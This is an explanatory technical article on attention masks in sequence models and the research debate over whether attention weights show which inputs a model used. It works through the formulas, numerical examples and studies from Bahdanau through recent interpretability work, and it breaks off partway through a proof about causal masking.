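# Global, causal and local attention in sequence models, and what each reveals about which inputs a model used

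## How attention works and what it means to read a model's focus

A sequence model takes an ordered list of items, such as the words of a sentence or the readings of a sensor, and uses them to predict something, such as the next word, a label or an answer. Most current sequence models use attention to combine information from different positions in the list. For each position, the model computes weights over the positions it may draw on, then mixes their contents in those proportions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, an architecture built around attention from which today's large language models descend.

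The weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to one, so they look like a record of how much the model used each input. People have read them that way from the start, and Vaswani and colleagues suggested that, as a side benefit, attention "could yield more interpretable models". How accurate this reading is depends on what the weights are computed from and which positions the design lets the model attend to.

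### Tokens, layers and states

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a position in the sequence. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and keeps one vector per position, called the position's state. A stack of layers then updates these states. The original 2017 transformer had six layers in each of its two halves and 512 numbers in each state.

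Each layer does two things. Attention brings in information from other positions, and then a small feed-forward network (an MLP) transforms the state at each position separately. Neither step overwrites the old state. A residual connection carries it past the step unchanged, and the model adds the step's output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the result as a running sum, leaving out a normalisation step:

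$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$. The starting vector stays in the sum at its own position, whatever the attention weights are. Because the feed-forward network works on one position at a time, only attention can move content from one position to another. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this fact to trace how certain trigger tokens affect a model's output. When attention to those tokens is blocked in every layer, the feed-forward networks cannot carry the information to the final position.

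### The formula, with numbers

A layer runs several attention computations side by side, called heads, each with its own learned parameters (eight per layer in the 2017 model). A head multiplies every state by three learned matrices and so gets three vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another position's key sets the weight, and the value is the content that the weight multiplies. In full:

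$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}+M\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position, and $d$ is the length of a query or key. $M$ is the mask, the rule that says which pairs of positions may exchange information: its entry is 0 for a permitted pair and minus infinity for a forbidden one. For position $i$ drawing on position $j$, the attention weight is

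$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d+M_{ij}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d+M_{im}\right)}$$

and the head's output for position $i$, before a final learned projection, is $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$. The division by $\sqrt d$ stops the dot products from growing with the length of the vectors, which would leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from.

We can compute the attention weights for "her", the third position in the sentence "Anna lost her keys yesterday", with one token per word. The vectors are invented, with $d=4$, and the query for "her" is (1, 1, 1, 1).

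| Token | Key | Scaled score | exp(score) | Weight, no mask | Weight, later positions masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| lost | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| her | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| keys | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.27 | 0 |
| yesterday | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0 |

In the last column, the mask adds minus infinity to the scores of "keys" and "yesterday". Their exponentials become zero, so the other three tokens share all the weight. The weight on "Anna" rises by half, although its score is unchanged. An attention weight is a share of a fixed total, so it depends on the scores of the other positions as well as its own. As Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) note in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, the softmax gives a position zero weight only if its score is minus infinity, so every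 permitted position gets some weight.

### Blocking before the softmax and after it

A mask acts on the scores before the softmax, but a model can also multiply some of the weights by zero after the softmax. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) does this with a gate, $[A \odot \text{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt d)]V$, where $A$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that the model learns to set for each input.

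The two operations sound alike but give different results. Suppose the values of "Anna", "lost" and "her" are the single numbers 6, 3 and 1 (real values are vectors), keep the later positions masked, and block "Anna" in each way:

| | Anna | lost | her | Sum of weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 4.8 |
| Mask before the softmax | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
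| Gate after the softmax | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.8 |

The mask removes "Anna" entirely, so the remaining tokens divide its share of the weight. The gate removes only the content of "Anna" and leaves its score in the denominator, so "lost" and "her" keep their small weights and two thirds of the total weight contributes nothing.

Under a mask, the head's output at position $i$ does not depend on the blocked position, and its derivative with respect to that position is zero, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) spells out. With a gate, the output can still depend on the blocked position. Replacing "Anna" with a name whose key matches the query less well raises the weights on "lost" and "her", so the output changes even though the gate is shut.

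Papers can blur the distinction when they describe the same experimental method. In 2023 Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout, which cuts chosen connections in a trained model. *Map the Flow* (2025), a study of video models, implements it by writing minus infinity into the mask. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) describes it as zeroing the attention weights, which taken literally could mean either row of the table. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026), Zheng, Lin and colleagues ran both kinds of edit on the opening token of a robot-control model and found that which one had the larger effect depended on what they measured. Masking the token disturbed the output of the attention layers nearly twice as much on average as setting its value to zero (5.67 against 2.96), because the attention it had received went to other tokens and brought in their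 content. But masking changed the robot's planned actions less in all 15 starting situations.

### Direction and range

Designers of a mask make two independent choices, direction and range. Direction determines whether a position may draw on both sides of the sequence or only backward. Range determines whether it may draw on all positions in the permitted direction, a window of nearby ones, or a set that the model selects. Together, these choices give six masks for the five-token sentence. Each row is a position, and each column is a position it might draw on, with x for permitted and a dot for forbidden.

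```
                     both ways        backward only

 unlimited           x x x x x        x . . . .
                     x x x x x        x x . . .
                     x x x x x        x x x . .
                     x x x x x        x x x x .
                     x x x x x        x x x x x

 window of 3         x x . . .        x . . . .
                     x x x . .        x x . . .
                     . x x x .        x x x . .
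                     . . x x x        . x x x .
                     . . . x x        . . x x x

 selected set of 2   x x . . .        x . . . .
                     x . . x .        x x . . .
                     x . . x .        x x . . .
                     . x . x .        . x . x .
                     . x . . x        . x . . x
```

The top row shows global (or full) attention, which has no limit on distance. The right-hand column shows causal attention, in which no position can draw on a later one, so global attention there covers only the current position and all earlier ones. The middle row shows local, or sliding-window, attention. The bottom row shows content-selected attention, and its two matrices are only examples because the selection changes with the input. For "her", it keeps the two best-scoring tokens from the worked example, which are "Anna" and "keys" without the causal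 restriction and "Anna" and "lost" with it.

The 2017 transformer used both masks in the top row. Its encoder, which processes the sentence to translate, attends in both directions. Its decoder, which produces the translation word by word, attends only backward because the later words do not exist yet. Vaswani and colleagues also proposed limiting attention to a neighbourhood of $r$ positions for very long inputs, to reduce computation rather than to make the model easier to read. Full attention over $n$ positions takes work proportional to $n^2$, while attention limited to a neighbourhood takes work proportional to $r \times n$. For 100,000 tokens and a neighbourhood of 1,000, this reduces the work a hundredfold.

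The word "causal" has two meanings in this literature. In "causal attention", it refers to order in time, not cause and effect. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) uses both senses in one passage. Its experiment cuts attention connections "to establish causality", and it leaves one direction alone because causal masking already blocks it.

"Local" and "global" have a second meaning in research on explaining models, where a local explanation accounts for one prediction and a global one for the model's behaviour in general, whatever the attention range. In *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023) simplify individual input series (local) and build a summary for each class (global), both from a model with ordinary unlimited attention. Draye and colleagues similarly use "global" for importance scores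 averaged over many variants of a task. Below, "local" and "global" describe the range of attention unless followed by "explanation".

### Reach, influence and faithfulness

The reach of a state is the set of inputs that could affect it. The masks and the number of layers determine this set before training. In "Anna lost her keys", with a backward window of three, the state at "keys" can draw on "lost", "her" and itself in the first layer. In the second layer, "Anna" is also within reach, because the states at "lost" and "her" may already contain information from it.

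Influence is how much an input actually affects a state or a prediction. An input outside the reach has no influence, and one inside it may have a great deal or almost none. Researchers therefore have to measure influence, which they do in broadly three ways.

One is the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the output to a tiny change in an input. Meister and colleagues turn it into a share by dividing by the total over all $n$ inputs:

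$$g(x_i)=\frac{\lVert \partial f/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert \partial f/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

with $f$ the model's output and $x_i$ the vector of token $i$. The same formula works for a state inside the model in place of the output, which makes it possible to ask which tokens a given state depends on. A gradient is cheap to compute, but it only describes very small changes around the actual input.

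The second way is to remove a token and run the model again. Write $\Delta_i$ for the size of the change in the prediction when token $i$ is missing. Meister and colleagues again divide by the total, so the share of token $i$ is

$$\frac{\Delta_i}{\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\dots+\Delta_n}$$

If deleting each of three words in turn shifts the predicted probability by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Removal can mislead when two words carry the same cue, because each can look unimportant while the other is still there. Deleting a word can also break the grammar, as in "Anna her keys yesterday", so a changed prediction may partly reflect that damage. Still, gradient shares and removal shares both add up to one, as attention weights do, which is why many studies correlate the three.

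The third way leaves the input alone and intervenes inside the model. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy a state from one run into the other and see how far the prediction follows. Suppose a model continues "Anna lost" with "her" and "Paul lost" with "his". Copy the first position's state after layer 5 from the Paul run into the Anna run. If the prediction flips to "his", later layers were still taking the name from that position. If nothing happens, the information had probably moved on to "lost" already. Barez and colleagues write the effect as

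$$s_S(x)=M(f(x))-M\left(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\right)$$

where $S$ is the part of the model under test, $\tilde h_S$ the activation copied in, and $M$ here a score for the output (not the mask), such as the margin between "her" and "his".

Attention knockout is narrower still, because it cuts a connection between two positions and leaves their states in place. *Map the Flow* reports the result as the relative change in the probability of the original answer, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.20 counts as −75%. Such percentages are hard to compare across models. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which uses log probabilities, warns that the same absolute change gives a larger percentage when the model was more confident to begin with. The result also depends on which layers are blocked. Researchers usually block several neighbouring layers together,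 three in *Instruction Anchor* (2026) and four in *Deneb-Vritra* (2026). In the study of language-switching triggers, layers 0 and 17 were critical for access to the trigger tokens, so a null result from a layer between them would be weak evidence about the model as a whole.

Almost any change to a model's computation may hurt its output somewhat, so a knockout needs a control. *Deneb-Vritra* blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* cuts the connections from a cultural identity to the item associated with it, and compares this with cutting the connections from an identity that has no such association. It treats the heads it has found as only correlational candidates until it has made the cut.

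These measurements are used to check explanations. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use an invented case to show how much the two can differ. A system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the more plausible highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, and that "inherently interpretable" designs must pass the same tests as any others. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation short of the full computation leaves something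 out.

### The argument for reading focus from attention

The case for restricting attention in order to understand a model rests on four steps, though few authors set out all of them together.

1. A mask limits the candidates. If the design forbids a position, the reader can cross it off the list of inputs that the model may have used.
2. Among the remaining candidates, the attention weight tracks use. A position with a weight of 0.67 contributed more to the result than one with 0.09.
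3. The state at a position stands for the token at that position, so that weight on the third state means use of the third word.
4. Therefore narrower attention is easier to read, because fewer positions carry weight and each of them points to an identifiable input.

The second step is close to what textbooks teach. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, lists among the advantages of attention that the weights offer some interpretability by showing which positions the model treats as relevant. Researchers have disputed this claim since 2019. The third step often goes unstated because a plot of attention weights labels its axes with words, although the weights apply to states. In the first layer the difference is small. In higher layers, each state is a sum to which many positions may have contributed, and *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) made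 it possible to measure how much of a state still comes from its own token. Meister and colleagues point out that if states and tokens correspond closely, a short list of influential states is also a short list of influential inputs.

The conclusion that fewer weights are "easier to read" can mean that they take less work to look at, or that a person who looks at them will more often be right about what the model used. Five weights certainly take less work to look at than five thousand, but the argument depends on the second, stronger meaning.

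## Global attention: every input may matter

People began reading attention weights as soon as there were any to read. Early neural translation systems packed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and their output got worse as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word and computed a fresh mix of these vectors for each word of the translation:

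$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector for source word $j$, and $c_i$ is the mix of these vectors that helps the model predict translated word $i$. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ come from a softmax, as in the transformer, but a small neural network computes the scores instead of queries and keys. The sum runs over the whole source sentence, so Luong and colleagues called the scheme "global" in 2015, when they compared it with a local one. On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, the global scheme raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 17.8 to 26.8.

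Plots of the weights looked like the word alignments a bilingual reader would draw. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight fell on "Area" for "zone", then moved back one English word for each of the next two French words. For the "l'" of "l'homme", the weight fell on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun. Bahdanau and colleagues treated $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that translated word $i$ comes from source word $j$.

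In the same section of their paper, however, they describe $h_j$ as holding information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around word $j$. Their encoder was a pair of recurrent networks that read the sentence one word at a time from opposite ends, each keeping a running summary. A large weight on $h_j$ could therefore mean that the model used word $j$, a neighbouring word or one further away.

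The transformer's encoder drops the recurrent networks and lets every position attend to every other in each layer. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, consists of such an encoder, and much of the research on reading global attention uses it. For a single head, and leaving out normalisation and the feed-forward network, the state at position $i$ after the first layer is

$$h_i^{(1)}=x_i+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$$

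where $x_j$ is the starting vector of token $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is its value vector after the head's output projection. Every $\alpha_{ij}$ is above zero, so after one layer every state can already contain every input. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes about 2.4 million attention weights for a text of 128 tokens. Counting one position per intermediate layer, a token has $128^{11}$ (about $10^{23}$) routes to any given state in the last layer.

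With global attention, the mask doesn't rule out any inputs. Inferring which inputs the model used therefore depends on the other two premises, that attention weights track use and that states represent tokens.

### Do the weights track use?

Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the first of these in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained models for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most had a recurrent encoder that read in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

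They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares how two measures rank every pair of words. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means that the two rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows the lowest and highest averages across their datasets.

| Encoder | Attention compared with | Lowest mean τ | Highest mean τ |
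|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, both directions | Gradients | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, both directions | Removing one word | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Each word on its own | Gradients | 0.48 | 0.84 |

On all but one dataset, gradients and removal agreed considerably better with each other than either did with attention. Part of attention's weak agreement with them could be noise, since a long text has many irrelevant words whose ranking means little, but the same noise should also have weakened the agreement between gradients and removal. Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or removal as the truth about importance. They also admit that attention might agree with both on the few most important words, which $\tau$ over all words would hide.

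In the other half of the study, they kept the encoder's states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times per text, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the model put most of its weight on "waste". Alternative weights concentrated on "was" gave the same score of 0.01, and shuffling changed the score by a median of 0.006. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in them reveal the diagnosis, and moving weight off those words changed the prediction.

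The weights can matter so little because the states they average may all have similar scores. In a yes-or-no classifier, the last layer reduces each state to a single score $s_t$, and the prediction depends on the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$. The scores in this example, for the review "what a waste", are invented. If the encoder has spread the negative sentiment over all three states, they might score −4, −4 and −5, and any weights would give a probability of a positive review between 0.007 and 0.018. If only the state at "waste" carries the sentiment, the scores might be 0, 0 and −5, and the probability could be anywhere from 0.007 to 0.5, depending on the weights.

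Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, varied how much the encoder mixes words. They compared recurrent encoders with convolutional ones, which mix each word only with the two words on either side, and with models that had no encoder. Their test was also narrower, because they asked only whether attention weights rank the states by importance, regardless of what information those states already held from other words. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to one, which is equivalent to masking those positions before the softmax.

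In the recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence usually had more effect than removing a random one. Yet in 84% to 90% of test cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. Ranking by gradient (how sensitive the decision is to each attention weight) often required fewer removals than ranking by the weights themselves. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the number of texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number on which the attention ranking did.

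The encoder made a large difference. Recurrent models that attended to individual words often kept their decision until most of the items with attention weight had been removed. Convolutional models changed their decision after fewer removals, and models without an encoder after fewer still. Without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. This fits the third row of the table above and suggests that much of the apparent failure of the weights came from labelling each one with the input at its position. These results come from classifiers with one or two attention layers, and Serrano and Smith caution that self-attention may behave differently.

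### What the reply concedes and disputes

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with everything else, while Jain and Wallace set the weights directly, separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one output to match, which makes it unsurprising that alternatives exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention offers *an* explanation, and that the existence of another does not make it false.

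They first checked which tasks needed attention at all. Giving every word equal attention weight barely lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for classifying news articles (from 0.964 to 0.960), but lowered it more for the diabetes records (from 0.775 to 0.706). They dropped the two news datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

Then they made the search for alternatives harder. They trained a complete second model to copy the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as far away as possible, using the loss

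$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\parallel\alpha_b)$$

TVD is the distance between the two models' predictions, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. On film reviews, one such model reached an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with attention weights that differed from the original's by 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69. Pushing the difference almost to the maximum lowered F1 to 0.885 on film reviews and to 0.643 on diabetes records. How freely the weights can vary depends on the task, and the hand-set alternatives had exaggerated this freedom.

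Their last test measured whether the attention weights help another model. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately, using weights from different sources to set how much each word counts. The figures are F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
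| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's attention weights clearly favor words that carry information about the answer. This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a recurrent model can put weight on an informative word and still draw the same information from the states of other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say their results should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation from attention.

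The argument that attention provides "an explanation" is still in use. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention over the sentences of a court case as a partial explanation, and checks it by removing the most attended sentences to see whether the prediction changes. The evidence comes from this removal, since the weights only select which sentences to test. *Order in the Court* (2021), which compares explanation methods, repeats Bastings and Filippova's question of why the faithfulness of attention matters when measures such as gradients already score the inputs. One answer is that a gradient measures an input's total effect but does not show which positions the information passed through. Attention weights are part of that route, and attempts to repair the weights try to recover it.

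### How much of a token stays in its own state

The 2019 dispute was about models with one or two attention layers over a separate encoder. In BERT, attention itself mixes information between tokens. *On Identifiability in Transformers* measures the extent of this mixing by computing how much of each hidden state's gradient attribution comes from the token at the same position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. The sentences averaged 58 tokens, so the final share is still about six times the 1.7% that an equal split would give each token. In the last two layers, a different token was the largest contributor in 30% of cases.

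A last-layer state can still identify its original token even when most of its sensitivity is to other tokens. In a second experiment, a learned linear map, followed by a search for the closest match among the tokens of the same sentence, recovered the original token from 93% of last-layer states. For interpreting attention, the token's share of the state's sensitivity matters more than whether the token can be recovered. If a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the last-layer state at "keys", the label "keys" gives the correct position but may describe the state's content poorly.

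*On Identifiability in Transformers* also proves that, in a long enough text, different attention weights can give a head the same output. The output is a weighted sum of one vector per token, and these vectors span at most $d_v$ dimensions, where $d_v$ is the length of a value vector. With more than $d_v$ tokens, some of the vectors are combinations of others. For $n$ tokens, the weights can change in at least $n-d_v-1$ independent directions while still adding up to one and leaving the output unchanged. BERT's value vectors have length 64, so a text of 128 tokens has at least 63 such directions.

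In the sentence "Anna lost her", with single-number values of 6, 3 and 1, weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gave an output of 4.8. Weights of 0.76, 0 and 0.24 give the same output, although "lost" then contributes nothing. The paper proposes subtracting the component of the weights that cannot affect the output, and calls the result effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removes a large peak on separator tokens, which mark the end of a passage. Some of the resulting weights can be negative, so they are no longer shares.

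The proof has the same limit as the hand-set weights of 2019. It shows that an observer could not work out the weights from the head's output alone. But the model computes one particular set of weights from its queries and keys, and the proof does not show what that set reveals.

### Following the weights through the layers

If the states are mixtures, one repair is to work out what each state is a mixture of. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, do this with a method called attention rollout. They average the weights over a layer's heads to get one matrix $W$ per layer, and add an identity matrix $I$ for the residual connection:

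$$A_\ell=0.5\,W_\ell+0.5\,I,\qquad \tilde A_\ell=A_\ell\,\tilde A_{\ell-1}$$

In the first layer, $\tilde A_1=A_1$. Row $i$ of $\tilde A_\ell$ is an estimate of how much each input token contributed to state $i$ after layer $\ell$. Multiplying the matrices multiplies the weights along each route from an input to the state and adds up the products.

Suppose "Anna lost her" is again the input, this time to a model with two layers and no causal mask. After the first layer, including the residual connection, the state at "Anna" is 0.90 "Anna", 0.05 "lost" and 0.05 "her". In the same order, the state at "lost" is 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, and the state at "her" is 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. In the second layer, most of the attention weight from "her" is on "lost".

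| Contribution to the final state at "her" | Anna | lost | her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-layer attention weights | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| With the residual connection | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Rolled out to the inputs | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The figure for "Anna" is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.26. The raw weight on "lost" is eight times the weight on "Anna", but after rollout the two are nearly equal, because much of what "her" received from the state at "lost" had come from "Anna".

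Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, a task in which the subject of the sentence should matter most. They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and correlated the effect with the weights in the last layer. Raw attention reached a rank correlation of 0.29 and rollout 0.71. A variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from each input, reached 0.70 and correlated somewhat better with gradients than rollout did (0.61 versus 0.54). The computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout.

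The gain nearly disappeared on sentiment classification with a pretrained model, where the correlations with gradients were all close to zero (0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow). *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that the original evaluation compared rollout and flow only with raw attention, and tested them only against importance scores from the same network. It proposes scores that combine each head's relevance with gradients for a chosen output class. Rollout doesn't depend on the class, so it gives the same scores whether one asks why a review was classified as positive or why it wasn't classified as negative.

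The formula assumes an even split between attention and the residual connection, though in a real layer either one may dominate. It also averages over heads, which hides a head that does something different from the rest, and it omits the feed-forward networks. Users of the method have become more careful about what they claim for it. For example, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to models that predict a number from a set of features, and specifies that "influence" means propagation under the rollout approximation, not the evolution of the model's states.

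### Weighting by the size of what moves

Rollout also treats equal weights as equal contributions, although a head multiplies each weight by a vector that may be long or short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the length of the product instead:

$$\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert=\alpha_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert,\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O$$

$W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's output projection. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06. A token with a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 1 contributes 0.30, which is five times as much despite having half the weight.

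The correction considerably changes which tokens appear to matter in BERT. Earlier researchers had found that many heads put very large weights on separator tokens and punctuation. Across 992 passages from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors of these tokens tend to be shorter where the weights are larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69 for separators and almost none (−0.06) for ordinary tokens. These tokens therefore contributed very little to the heads' output despite their large weights, an early observation of what researchers now call attention sinks. Common words also generally had shorter vectors than rare ones, which the attention weights did not show. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues got cleaner word alignments from the vector lengths than from the weights, so Bahdanau and colleagues' reading of attention as alignment works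 better when it takes these lengths into account.

However, length doesn't capture direction. If one token contributes (3, 0) and another (−3, 0), each scores 3, but they cancel out. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers don't use. And the measure describes states in only one layer, so the problem of the mixed labels remains in higher layers.

### Why a head attends where it does

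All these repairs take the weights as given and correct what people infer from them. Research on large language models has increasingly turned to how the weights arise, and a recent negative result helps to explain the shift. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word, which the model sometimes uses anyway. In the hard cases, where most failures occur, the words "Do not" received no less attention on average when the model failed than when it succeeded. Their average share was 0.006 in both cases. The forbidden word received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal rather than a direct indicator of use. Its figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could easily miss a few heads that made the difference.

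*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines individual attention heads. The same group, at the AI company Anthropic, had previously mapped how a model's internal features (directions in its states that often correspond to a recognisable concept) affect one another and the output, but those maps held the attention weights fixed. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", they showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", but not why it attended to that word.

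The new method starts from the score before the softmax, which is a product of the two states involved. With $x_q$ the state at the position that attends and $x_k$ the state at the position it attends to, the score is $x_q^{\top}W_{QK}x_k$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained for the purpose, rewrites each state as a sum of a fairly small number of features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of features:

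$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{a}\sum_{b}u_a w_b\,\left(v_a^{\top}W_{QK}v_b\right)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $u_a$ is the strength of feature $a$ at the attending position, $w_b$ is the strength of feature $b$ at the attended position, and $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the features' directions. Researchers can sort the terms by size to see which pairs of concepts produced the score. They can then decide which heads are worth explaining by calculating head loading, which estimates how much of one feature's effect on another passed through each head.

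In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads combined two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally", but only where a chosen 3% to 10% of the heads compute their attention scores. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names. They needed that many heads because heads in later layers seemed to compensate. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough.

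More surprisingly, on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the heads that fetched the answer responded to a "correct answer" feature on option B, "1945". These heads tended to attend to correct answers even without a signal that the model had to choose one. A plot of attention weights would have shown only that the model attended to option B.

This comes closer to an explanation than the weights alone, and the interventions support it with causal evidence, which the 2019 correlations did not provide. But it explains scores, not weights, and a weight can change while its score stays the same, as the weight on "Anna" did under the mask. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at competing positions by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They left the effect of word order for later work. Whatever the autoencoder fails to capture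 also goes into error terms that nobody can interpret.

Other groups approach the same question without a full list of features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals that earlier parts of a model write into tokens and that cause a head to attend to those tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the shared query-key space into a few interpretable components, such as a word's category.

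All such accounts share a problem, which is that a head's role in one prompt may not be its role in general. Kamath and colleagues label heads by what they do in a particular prompt, and do not expect the labels to hold across other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) later introduced an interactive tool for investigating attention heads. The tool is modelled on earlier displays that show how a single feature or neuron responds across the full range of a model's data.

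## Causal attention: no position sees what comes after it

A causal mask rules out some inputs for every position except the last, whereas unlimited attention in both directions rules out none. The mask is needed for training because a language model learns by predicting the next token at every position of a text at once. If the state at "lost" could draw on the next token, "her", the model could copy the answer instead of predicting it.

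### The guarantee

In a causal transformer, the state at position $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$, however many layers the model has. This can be proved by induction on the layers.

1. Before the first layer, the state at position $i$ comes from token $i$ and its place in the sequence.
2. Suppose that after some layer, every state depends only on tokens up to its own position. In the next layer, a head at position $i$ computes its weights from the query at $i$ and the keys at positions 1 to $i$, because the mask removes all later scores from the softmax. It applies these weights to values at the same positions. None of these vectors depends on a token after $i$.
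3. The residual connection adds the old state at $i$, and the feed-forward network and the normalisation step work on position $i$ alone. So the new state also depends only on tokens 1 to $i$.

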